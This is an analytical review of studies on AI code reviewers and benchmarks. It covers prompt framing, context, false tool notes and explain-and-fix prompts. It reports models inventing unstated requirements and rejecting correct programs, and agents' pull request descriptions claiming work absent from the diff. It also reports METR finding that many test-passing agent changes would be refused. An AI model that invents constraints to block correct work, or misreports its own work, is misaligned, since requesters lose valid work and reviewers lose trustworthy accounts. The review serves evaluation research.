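The request should matter more when the fault is a failure to do what was asked. Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, using 492 short Python programs that AI tools had written for a public set of programming problems. Each problem came with a description and tests for correctness, and 258 of the programs failed their tests. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged every program with and without the description, three times each.

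Gemini judged 63.89% of the programs correctly with the description and 55.56% without it. The lower figure is barely above the 52.4% that a reviewer would get by rejecting every program. GPT-4o judged 68.50% correctly with the description and also did worse without it.

The reviewers also had to propose corrected code, and leaving out the description hurt their performance more here. Gemini's proposals broke 13.53% of the previously correct programs when it had the description and 23.79% when it didn't. As in the relaxed shop, a reviewer that has to guess the purpose of working code may guess wrong and change the code to fit.

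The description did not make these models reliable. Even with it, GPT-4o approved only 42.07% of a separate set of 164 correct reference solutions. The problems are also much simpler than real code changes. They may have been in the models' training data, and the function names presumably still hinted at what the functions were for. Both would help a reviewer that lacks the description, so the experiment may understate how much the description helps when a task is new.

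*Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used real changes and varied task context and code context separately. Eight models judged the quality of 1,080 changes, half merged and half not. The models saw either the diff alone or the diff with added context, which could include the issue, the author's pull request description, and the full function or class before and after the change. The averages for the four commercial models were as follows.

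| Added to the diff | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.08% | 28.22% |
| The issue | 57.66% | 45.28% |
| The pull request description | 62.12% | 49.69% |
| Both texts | 64.37% | 50.46% |
| The surrounding code | 51.76% | 42.23% |
| Both texts and the surrounding code | 64.74% | 50.14% |

The texts raised the scores more than the code did, and adding the code to the texts made almost no difference. Hu and colleagues conclude that understanding the developer's intent matters more for this task than having the full surrounding code.

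The accuracy column suggests that conclusion is too strong. On a set split equally between the two correct verdicts, random guessing is right 50% of the time, and always giving the verdict counted as positive yields an F1 of 66.7%, higher than any in the table. GPT-4o's precision and F1 imply that it gave the positive verdict to about 58% of the changes when shown only the diff and about 88% when also shown both texts. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the models giving that verdict more often. The texts clearly affected the verdicts, but these figures do not show that the models learned to tell good changes from bad ones.

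Both experiments used models from 2023 to early 2025. Newer models might use a request better, or they might need it less because they infer more from the code. Song's GPT-5.4 sessions compare a 2026 model with and without the request, but on errors that mostly don't depend on it.

### Adding the surrounding code

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether code context helps AI reviewers. Eight models reviewed 100 pull requests that human reviewers had commented on. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each reported fault matched something a person had flagged. In the "diff only" condition, the models found 21% to 31% of the flagged issues according to the results table, although the abstract gives the lower end as 15%.

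Kumar then added code related to the change and, in a third condition, outlines of the tests. All eight models scored lower with the most context than with the least, on a scale that combines precision and recall with several other measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 to 0.135 with the related code, and to 0.122 with the test outlines. The drop was steepest on changes whose issues required knowledge of the surrounding file, where the added code should have helped most. Sonnet's score on those changes fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

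The "diff only" prompt also included the pull request's title, a shortened description and a model-written summary of the main changes. Kumar reports, without giving figures, that adding this summary was the most valuable improvement to the prompts and reduced invented faults. Every condition included some task context, so the experiment did not test the effect of removing it. It shows only that reviewers who already had an account of the change did worse when given additional code.

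Kumar attributes the decline to the models losing track of which lines to examine when changed and unchanged lines are mixed in one long text. A simpler explanation is that the new material may have pushed parts of the diff out of the prompts. The prompts averaged about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first condition and 2,200 in the second, yet the excerpts from changed files alone could take 400 to 800 tokens. The diff was already incomplete, because the prompts showed at most four files and the median pull request in the collection changed six. Some of the issues that people had flagged may therefore have been in code missing from the prompts.

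*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of choosing the code to add. It has 200 pull requests and 1,505 issues that experienced engineers had confirmed. The models received no extra code, three excerpts that shared words with the change, or three excerpts that a second model rated as similar in meaning. In a fourth condition, they worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and chose what to look up. The title and description were the same throughout, so here too only the code context varied. The table shows F1 scores.

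| Model | No added code | Shared words | Similar meaning | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | 14.6% | 13.5% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.7% | 10.0% | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.0% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 14.0% | 14.7% | 14.4% | 6.8% |

The shared-words column differs from the published one, which appears to list the results under the wrong models. Zhang and colleagues also give each model's recall separately for issues that require only the diff, the whole file or the whole project. In the columns on either side, the average of these three figures, weighted by the number of issues, matches the model's overall recall. In the shared-words column, each average matches the recall printed for a different model. The paper reports that the shared-words excerpts cut Claude's F1 by 31%. With the rows reassigned,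 the excerpts raise Claude's F1 by 0.2 points and change no model's by more than 0.7.

Poorly chosen code therefore seems to have done little good or harm in this experiment. This is a weaker finding than Kumar's, and it counts against the idea that extra code generally confuses reviewers. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) also points to differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed almost as well with the single best search match as with ideally chosen files, while the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-4o varied more with the amount of code. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), the score fell most when the model had to report one main fault instead of a list of candidates, and the paper treats such a list as necessary for added code to help. That system combined the faults reported with and without extra code, then discarded the weaker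 ones, which may have protected it from distraction.

Letting the model fetch code itself had a much larger effect. Claude's precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, but its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1% because it made far fewer comments. The other four models lost more than they gained. They ran inside a tool that another company had built around its own models, so their results may not predict how they would perform in agents designed for them.

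The agents did relatively better on issues that required more than the diff. As an agent, DeepSeek found 8.0% of project-level issues and 4.3% of those visible in the diff, whereas without extra code it found a slightly smaller share of project-level issues than of those in the diff. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents focus too much on distant files and miss obvious faults nearby. This comparison is less reliable, though, because the agents' recall figures by level are inconsistent with their overall figures.

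The project-level figures also cannot show how well a reviewer uses the request. Zhang and colleagues classed an issue as project-level if finding it required other files or the pull request's title and description. The category therefore includes both faults that depend on what the author was asked to do and faults that depend on a function elsewhere in the project.

### The request and the agent's case for its work

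A pull request description can inform a reviewer about the task, but it is the author's account of it. Hu and colleagues, unusually, tested the description separately from the issue. In their second task, models had to pick out the line on which a human reviewer had commented. The four commercial models' first guess was right 16.4% of the time with the bare diff, 18.9% with the issue and 16.6% with the description. The description had changed the models' quality scores more than the issue did, but it barely helped them locate the problem. The differences are small and people wrote the descriptions, so this is only weak evidence of how a reviewing model would treat an agent's description.

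Agents' descriptions of their own work deserve particular caution. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,247 pull requests by agents in which the most common inconsistency was a description that claimed work absent from the diff. The paper also summarises findings that seeing the agent's full working history helps models choose between alternative patches, though the agent's reasoning can mislead them, and that the full history did not give the best balance between catching wrong patches and accepting right ones.

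A history mixes kinds of evidence that a reviewer should treat differently. The requester's messages are evidence of what the requester wanted, test output is evidence of what the code did, and the agent's reasoning is evidence only of how the agent understood the task. Estes and colleagues propose extracting short items from the history, each with a reference to its source step. They would label the agent's reasoning as the agent's own explanation and tell the reviewer whether a test belonged to the project or the agent wrote it.

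Suppose, as an invented example, that in 100 changes the requester altered the task by chat in 6 cases and the agent misread the task in 8 others. A reviewer that sees only the original request raises 6 false alarms, one for each altered task, and catches, say, 6 of the 8 misreadings. Showing it the full history, including the agent's reasoning, removes the false alarms. But if that reasoning persuades the reviewer to accept half of the misreadings it would have caught, it now catches only 3. Avoiding 6 false alarms while missing 3 more defects is worthwhile only if a missed defect does less than twice as much harm as a false alarm. If the reviewer instead sees all of the requester's messages but none of the agent's reasoning, it avoids the false alarms and still catches 6 misreadings.

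The size of the persuasion effect in that example is a guess, because none of these experiments measured it. Song's same-session reviewer saw both the request and the history, and the history contained no defence of the errors. Other researchers don't have reviewers compare the change with the request at all. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 pull requests by agents, used four reviewing agents but excluded one that would check whether a change matched its description. The stated reason was that another agent had to fix whatever the reviewers reported, and that agent could not add missing functionality that nobody had specified.

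The experiments reasonably support telling a reviewer what the requester asked for. Reviewers did better with the request when it determined what counted as a fault, and the losses in Song's experiments were small, untested or inconsistent. The results for surrounding code depend on the model and the choice of excerpts, so an operator would have to test it on their own reviewer. The case for including the agent's justification is weakest, mainly because so little evidence isolates its effect from that of the request.

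Estes and colleagues plan to compare reviewers who see the diff alone, the raw history, or the extracted evidence, first with people and then with models. Their main measure will be how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. The extracted evidence would include both the agent's task prompt and its explanations, so the study would also need a condition with the prompt alone to show which of the two made the difference.

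## Experiments that change how the review question is put

Even a small difference in the wording of a reviewing model's role instructions can also change its task frame. A model asked to verify that code follows secure coding guidelines succeeds by confirming that it does, while a model asked to identify violations of the same guidelines may seem to succeed only by finding some. Several researchers have measured the effect of such differences by keeping the code fixed and changing the question or the accompanying remarks.

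### The same code with different surroundings

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai et al., 2026) tested eight models on judging whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable to attack. The main set had 435 vulnerable C or C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. Another 1,242 Java and 970 Python samples were all vulnerable, so they could show changes in recall but not in false alarms.

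Each cue had a reassuring and an alarming version. These are some of the pairs, paraphrased.

| What changed | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Task wording | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of those guidelines |
| Stated stakes | Recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly | Missing a vulnerability can lead to a security breach |
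| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked the code vulnerable |
| Author's reputation | A principal security engineer wrote it | A newly hired junior developer wrote it |

Shahriar and colleagues group the first two rows together as framing. They call a model susceptible to a cue if its probability of flagging code differs between the reassuring and alarming versions. To compare models, they divide the gap in recall between the two versions by the model's recall under a neutral instruction. A model that finds 60% of vulnerabilities under the neutral instruction, 50% with the reassuring cue and 70% with the alarming one would score 20 ÷ 60, or 33%. Averaged across the models, susceptibility was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for an earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author's reputation.

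Every model found more vulnerabilities with the alarming framing. The other cues had less predictable effects. GPT-5.2, for instance, found fewer vulnerabilities when the prompt described the code as already marked vulnerable.

Asking for violations raised recall on the C and C++ functions by an average of 16.1 points over the neutral instruction, while asking for verification lowered it by 3.5. Of the two statements about stakes, the reassuring remark about smooth development lowered recall by 25.4 points, and the warning about a breach barely changed it.

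Asking for violations instead of verification raised recall by 19.6 percentage points, but it also raised the share of harmless functions flagged by 18.3 points. Precision stayed between 49% and 55% across all cues. In a hypothetical example with 100 vulnerable and 100 harmless functions, a reviewer might flag 50 vulnerable and 46 harmless functions under a calm instruction, and 70 vulnerable and 64 harmless functions under an alarming one. The reviewer finds 20 more vulnerabilities and raises 18 more false alarms under the alarming instruction, and its precision is 52% both times.

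Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the cues change how willing a model is to flag code but don't make it better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code. The models' stated reasons support this. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the prompt attributed them to the security expert. It identified the real vulnerability in two of the nine, was partly right about two others and was clearly wrong about the remaining five.

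However, flagging functions at random would give 50% precision on this set, so the models could hardly tell the two groups apart under any wording. Such a reviewer can catch more defects only by raising more false alarms. A reviewer that understood the code better might benefit more from being told to look harder.

### Claims that a model could check

A label such as "marked safe" gives a reviewer no specific claim to check against the code. Liu and Gao (2026) tested more detailed evidence in *Trusting the Tool*. They built a static analyser whose notes listed the risky operations in a function and the checks that protected each one. Models then audited vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, with either true or false notes about the same operations. The false notes either listed a protective check that the vulnerable function lacked (a false assurance) or reported that the repaired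 function lacked a check it actually had (a false alarm).

The models deferred more to the false assurances than to the false alarms. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes but only 64% with false assurances. It correctly cleared more of the repaired functions with false alarms (79%) than with true notes (67%). This may be because, in its answers, it typically responded to an alarm by looking for the missing check and finding it, but often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on. It disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances.

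Liu and Gao then tested seven other models, after writing down their prediction and planned analysis. They measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes. False assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The difference between the two effects averaged 16 points after rounding (95% confidence interval 10 to 24).

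If the models had just become more or less willing to flag overall, they would have followed both kinds of false note equally. So Shahriar and colleagues' explanation may fit vague cues better than specific claims that a model can check.

When a separate prompt asked deepseek-chat to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so the models' failure to dispute assurances was mostly not due to inability. Changing the audit instructions helped less reliably. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose that wording, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, which could be chance. Running the separate check first and showing the model which claims had been refuted raised detection from 54% to 66% on another new set. A second model, qwen-plus, gained half as much, which could also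 be chance.

This matters for reviews of an agent's work because an agent's description of its change is mostly assurances. If the strict shop's agent wrote that the page never shows an outdated price, a reviewing model might accept this without checking where the saved price comes from. Liu and Gao tested notes from a tool, so it is still a guess that models would defer to another agent in the same way.

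### Asking for a verdict, an explanation and a fix

Instructions that require more output can also change the verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) used more than 700 short Python tasks from three public benchmarks, each with a written requirement, a correct solution and a buggy one. Without running the code, five models judged whether each solution met its requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and corrected code whenever the answer was no.

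The table shows how often each model rejected correct programs. The figures are averages that give the three benchmarks equal weight.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 26.9% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 45.6% | 37.1% | 61.9% |

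All five models rejected more correct programs with the third prompt than with the first. Asking only for an explanation increased wrong rejections in three models and reduced them in two. The largest change was on the MBPP benchmark, where the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

The third prompt helped the models catch buggy programs, reducing the average share they accepted from 11.5% with the first prompt to 7.9%. But it also raised the share of correct programs they rejected from 41.9% to 60.7%. With equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, that is about five new false alarms for each additional buggy program caught.

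The prompts required the yes or no before the explanation, so models like GPT-4o, which do no hidden reasoning, gave their verdict before writing any argument. Writing the explanation is therefore unlikely to have led these models to find faults, and the instruction itself must have changed the outcome. Asking for a fix may imply that something needs fixing. Jin and Chen acknowledge that their prompts may have implied different review criteria.

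GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 answers. In 93% of those, it rejected the program but gave an explanation that supported accepting it.

The two researchers had found a similar pattern with three models in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025). They also tried two prompts without a request for a fix. One had the model list the program's obligations and then check each one, and the other had it describe the required and actual behaviour separately and then compare them. In 14 of 18 comparisons, the models accepted more correct programs with these prompts than with the plain yes-or-no prompt. But the study included no buggy programs, so a prompt that led models to approve everything would have scored 100%.

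The two papers also report different rates for the same model. With the verdict-only prompt on the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of correct programs in the earlier paper and 26.2% in the later one. The rates evidently depend on details of the setup, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### Constraints that nobody stated

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 wrong rejections by the main reason the model gave. In 48.2%, the model claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In 14.1%, it invented a requirement. In 13.2%, it claimed the program had an error at a boundary, such as confusing "less than" with "at most", and in 11.7%, it misread the stated requirement.

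Here is an invented example of a correct function that a reviewer rejects for breaking an unstated rule. The shop asks for a function that returns the names of all products below a given price. It keeps its product list in the order in which it wants customers to see them. The agent writes:

```
def cheaper_than(products, limit):
    return [p.name for p in products if p.price < limit]
```

The reviewing model answers no because the function does not sort the products from cheapest to most expensive, and it proposes a version that does. Suppose the list contains a bag for £3, a pen for £2 and a cup for £5, and the limit is £4. The agent's function returns the bag and then the pen, while the reviewer's version returns the pen first.

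Many shopping sites sort by price, so this is an understandable guess, but sorting was not in the request and the shop does not want it.

Jin and Chen designed a filter to overturn such rejections by running both the original program and the proposed fix. It runs them on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement. If both programs pass and behave identically, the filter treats the fix as unnecessary and accepts the original. It also accepts the original if only the fix fails. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and may ask the model to judge again.

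For the product list, the result depends on the tests. If a test requires the bag to come before the pen, the reviewer's version would fail it, so the filter would approve the agent's function. If the only test has a single cheap product, both versions pass, but they return different orders on the generated inputs, so the rejection stands. The filter can therefore correct for an invented constraint when a test reflects what the requester wanted, or when the constraint makes no difference on the generated inputs.

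In Jin and Chen's experiment, the filter cut wrong rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The share of buggy programs accepted rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model and benchmark. These conditions were favourable because the filter had access to the benchmark's own tests, while reviewers of new code often have no tests for the behaviour a change adds.

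### Repeats on newer models

The models Jin and Chen tested date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models, mostly small and inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. It used the original programs and prompts, added Java translations of some tasks, and checked whether the programs labelled correct were in fact correct.

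Many of the labels were wrong. The released code for MBPP defined tests but never ran them, so the verification step passed any program that loaded. Stronger tests and closer reading of the requirements exposed further errors. The table shows how much these corrections matter.

| Models and labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
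| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, labels also checked against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

All six models still rejected more correct programs when they had to explain and fix, at least with the labels in the third row. But the newer models rejected correct programs far less often than the older ones, even with the same labels. The figures in the last row may be slightly too low because Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

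More capable models also seem less affected by the prompt. With the labels from the third row, asking for an explanation and a fix raised Claude Haiku 5.5's wrong-rejection rate by 7.8 points, to 18.6%. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5, the larger model from the same release, rose by 1.9 points, to 3.8%.

The richer prompt may be worthwhile for a developer who reads the explanations. Farrag estimates that among 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, it would add two false alarms and produce about nine fixes that pass the tests. An automatic rule that uses only the verdict would get the false alarms but not the fixes.

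The filter also helped less than before, overturning 62 of 195 supposedly wrong rejections. In 82 of the others, the fix and the original gave different outputs on some generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases and supported the fix in 57, so the reviewers had often been right to reject a program labeled "correct".

A reviewer that can run code may still test the wrong thing. Farrag gave the same explain-and-fix prompt to OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, for 300 programs. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own fix in place of the submitted program. This can show that the fix works, but not that the original was faulty. The agent caught all the buggy programs but also rejected 18.2% of those labelled correct.

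*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the same imbalance in hardware design. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of short descriptions of circuits, one correct and one buggy in each pair. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the 12 models rejected between 2% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 59% (GPT-4.1) of the correct designs. Mahmud names invented requirements as one of three recurring causes, but does not count how often they occurred. Examples include delays, reset styles and coding conventions that were not in the specification.

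Mahmud also tested whether it matters if the reason comes before or after the verdict. For three models, asking for the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 points. Asking for a more detailed trace after the verdict did not help. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when it traced the design before deciding, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs. So asking for an explanation does not necessarily make reviews worse. In Jin and Chen's prompts, the explanation came after the verdict, too late to correct it.

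### Telling a different frame from a habit of finding fault

A reviewer might reject the shop's function because the reviewer thinks sorting is part of the task. Or the reviewer might be inclined to reject most things and have chosen sorting as a plausible complaint. Both lead to the same false alarm, and one review is not enough to tell them apart.

One test would be to show the model three cases in separate sessions: the agent's function, the sorted version, and the agent's function again with "keep the shop's own order" added to the request.

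| | Agent's function | Sorted version | Agent's function, with the order stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model assumes that sorting is required | Rejects | Approves | Approves |
| The model tends to find fault | Rejects | Rejects for another reason | Rejects for another reason |

An experimenter would need many functions, since a model can have both problems. Some should have real faults, such as returning products at exactly the limit. Otherwise, a model that merely became more lenient after reading the added sentence would seem to have corrected its frame. None of these studies ran this test.

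The evidence they do provide points to both causes. Recall and false alarms rose together in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, which looks like a general lowering of the threshold for flagging. GPT-4o's rejections of programs that its own explanations defended look like the same shift. Invented and misread requirements made up only about a quarter of the reasons for rejection that Jin and Chen counted. The true share could be higher or lower, because some complaints about logic may rest on a different reading of the task, and some of the rejected programs probably had real defects.

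Farrag's closer look at the disputed programs gives more support to differences in interpretation as an explanation. Under the explain-and-fix prompt, 135 of the supposedly correct programs were each rejected by at least one model. Of these, 77 turned out to be defective, 29 had ambiguous requirements, and only 23 had no defect that Farrag could find. The other six kept their earlier classification. Some of the defects appeared only at numeric limits, for example when a number becomes too large for Java's integer type. Whether such defects matter to the requester depends on the task's constraints. Counting these programs as correct would raise the wrong rejection rates in the last row of the earlier table to 5.0% and 8.7%.

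The distinction is less clear when the operator's instructions cause the fault-finding. A model that takes "please fix the code" to mean it should find something to fix judges success differently from the requester, who only wants to know whether the code is right. That is a task-frame mismatch even if the model understands every constraint. Rewording the instructions should reduce it. But in Jin and Chen's results, and in Farrag's results with the most carefully checked labels, the plain yes-or-no question already produced about two thirds as many wrong rejections as the fullest prompt. Most of the problem must therefore come from something other than the request for explanations and fixes.

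## Benchmarks: missed defects, and graders with their own view of the task

A benchmark for code reviewers is a fixed set of changes with an answer key listing the defects a reviewer should report. In four benchmarks published in 2026, the best AI setup in each found between about 30% and 66% of the listed defects. Both the models and the answer keys differ between benchmarks. Some keys list problems that human reviewers raised, and others list problems they missed.

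### Defects that human reviewers reported

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, turned human review comments into tests. They started with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests. GPT-5.2 removed comments that a test could not check, such as questions and praise, then wrote tests for the rest. The researchers kept a test only if it failed on the code under review and passed after the code's author had addressed the comment. Finally, a coding agent had to make the test pass with only the human comment to guide it. This left 234 comments on 184 pull requests.

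To score a review tool, the researchers give its comments to the same coding agent, which revises the change, and then run the tests. A tool can therefore get credit for a comment worded quite differently from the human one.

| Tool | Comments written | All tests passed | Tests that run the code | Tests that inspect its text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 32.1% | 38.1% | 30.7% |
| Devin Review | 1,344 | 24.8% | 31.0% | 23.4% |
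| PR-Agent | 524 | 23.1% | 38.1% | 19.8% |
| Codex | 324 | 20.1% | 38.1% | 16.1% |

The four tools together passed 97 of the 234 tests, or 41.5%. The paper's headline figure of about 40% is this combined result, and no single tool passed a third of the tests. The individual scores are close to the 21% to 31% that Kumar's models scored on SWE-PRBench, which also uses human comments as its answer key.

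The tools did best on comments about functional correctness and robustness, such as how the code handles unusual inputs. They did worst on documentation and design, and they passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the maintainability tests. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues suggest that these comments often depend on a project's own conventions. For example, a reviewer on the Lightning-AI project asked for the variable `IS_COLAB`, which was fine in general, to be replaced with `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` because the existing code did it that way.

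A convention like this is a constraint in the task frame, although it rarely appears in the request. In the Lightning-AI case, a reviewing model could have found the convention by reading more of the project. The paper recommends writing these conventions down in a file that agents read, such as AGENTS.md.

Two annotators examined 92 of the tools' other comments, on six pull requests, and judged 77 (84%) useful. These comments contained valid points that the human reviewers had not raised.

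LangChain, which sells tools for building AI agents, made a similar benchmark from trusted reviewers' comments on its own product. The benchmark has 59 tasks with 64 known issues, and the strongest runs found about 30% of the issues (Hollon, 2026, *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench*). One issue was a database query that fetched and deleted a record by its ID without checking which customer the record belonged to, a check the project's rules require. Another was a rewritten endpoint (an address through which programs request data) that had lost a filter, which a reviewer could notice only by comparing the old and new versions.

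LangChain's scoring penalizes agents less when the answer key is incomplete. If an agent reports an issue that isn't in the key, a judging model decides whether the code supports it, and a supported issue counts towards precision. Hollon reports that the agents missed most of the listed issues but that their findings were generally valid.

### Defects that human reviewers missed

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built *CR-Bench* from bugs that users reported after a change had been merged. They started with SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues paired with the changes that fixed them. For each fix, they used the project's version history to find the pull request that had introduced the lines the fix removed. The task is to review that earlier pull request, and the answer key contains the bug that was later fixed.

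A model filtered out bugs that a careful reviewer could not reasonably have found through logic, boundary cases or the rules for using an interface. The researchers also checked the 174 bugs in the main test set by hand. This selection favours faults that are visible from the code, like the price page's timeout in the wrong unit, and probably leaves out many like the old price in the strict shop.

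Every bug in CR-Bench got past the original human review, so human reviewers would score zero against its answer key. In the Code Review Agent Benchmark, the human score is 100%, because the answer key consists of what humans reported. Neither score measures whether people or models review better.

Pereira and colleagues tested two ways of reviewing. In the first, a model read the diff and description once and listed its findings. In the second, it did the same, then reviewed the change again with an explicit instruction to find bugs it had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the comments into those that identified the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise (wrong, irrelevant or insignificant comments). The comment counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages, assuming one comment matched each bug found.

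| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Comments, approximately | Noise, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 47 (27%) | 1,320 | 220 (16%) |
| GPT-5.2, pressed for more | 57 (33%) | 1,120 | 380 (34%) |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 32 (18%) | 910 | 230 (26%) |
| GPT-5-mini, pressed for more | 48 (28%) | 1,500 | 790 (52%) |

Pressing GPT-5.2 for more bugs produced ten more real ones and about 160 more noisy comments. GPT-5-mini produced about 35 more noisy comments for each additional bug. A model that has already reported what it can find may misunderstand the task by taking the instruction to mean that more bugs must exist. Or it may just be lowering its threshold for reporting, as the models in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment seemed to do.

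Precision is misleading here. Under pressure, GPT-5.2's precision rose from 3.6% to 5.1%, while the share of its comments that were useful in any way fell from 84% to 66%. Its precision was low mostly because the answer key lists only one bug per change, while GPT-5.2 wrote seven or eight comments per change in its single pass. Even if it had found all 174 bugs with that many comments, its precision would have been only 13%.

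### Benchmarks from companies that sell reviewers

GitHub also has a benchmark called ReviewBench, unrelated to LangChain's. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026) introduced it in October in *ReviewBench*, using representative pull requests from GitHub and an answer key drawn from several sources. It contains 219 proposed changes to open-source projects, according to *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026). At a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together found 66.2% of the critical bugs, while the best single-model setup found 61.3%.

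These scores are about twice those on the other benchmarks. Better models may explain some of the difference, but the scores also cover only critical bugs, while the Code Review Agent Benchmark includes many complaints about documentation and style.

GitHub's precision figure comes from experiments with its Copilot product, not from ReviewBench. In the middle of the product's three tiers, 75% of comments pointed to real issues, the highest share of any tier. GitHub estimates that this tier caught 61% of issues. This recall figure is an estimate because nobody has a complete list of the defects in live pull requests.

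Copilot's cheapest tier runs four reviewers and publishes a comment only when enough of them raise the same issue. This should remove constraints that a single reviewer invented. But if three reviewers misread the request in the same way and one reads it correctly, the vote would discard the correct objection.

Several benchmark publishers, including GitHub and LangChain, have a commercial interest in the results. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* reports that Greptile, which sells an AI reviewer, gave its own product a score of 82%, whereas a rival's run on the same repositories gave 45%. DeepSource is also a seller, as is Qodo, whose *AI code review benchmarks* acknowledges that "the vendor's own product often wins".

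Qodo's benchmark adds 580 faults to 100 merged pull requests. This guarantees that the answer key contains real departures from the original code, and Qodo says people validated the faults. DeepSource objects that a language model invented the faults and that nothing shows they resemble the ones developers make. It also says Qodo has not published the list of inserted faults, so outsiders cannot reproduce the scores. Independent researchers can have commercial ties too. One of the people behind the Code Review Agent Benchmark works for SonarSource, which sells code analysis tools.

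### Changes that pass the tests and that maintainers refuse

Benchmarks for acting agents raise the same problem, because an automatic grader is a kind of reviewer. Its tests accept or reject a change based on what the test author thought the change should do. If the test author's task frame differs from the requester's, the verdict can be wrong even when the tests run correctly.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people screened for quality. An agent receives an issue and the project's code, and tests determine whether its change succeeds. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an experiment in which four maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes for 95 of these tasks. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They said whether they would merge each change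 or ask for revisions, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

The 296 changes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the tests. METR counted changes that failed the tests as refused. On that basis, the share of changes that the maintainers would merge was a third to a half of the share that passed the tests.

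Maintainers also disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR had them judge 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after the correction, the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The corrected merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

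This correction may overstate how many of the agents' changes are good, because it assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If maintainers accept 68% of good changes, 10% of bad ones and 34% of an agent's changes overall, then about 41% of the agent's changes are good, not 50%. On the other hand, some maintainers may have recognised the human changes, since their own projects had merged them. That would inflate the 68% and make the correction too small.

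METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, so noise mattered less. The agents' scores were again about half of what the tests implied.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a change:

- It did not solve the problem in the issue, or its solution had bugs.
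- It broke other code.
- Its code was verbose, or it did not follow the project's standards.

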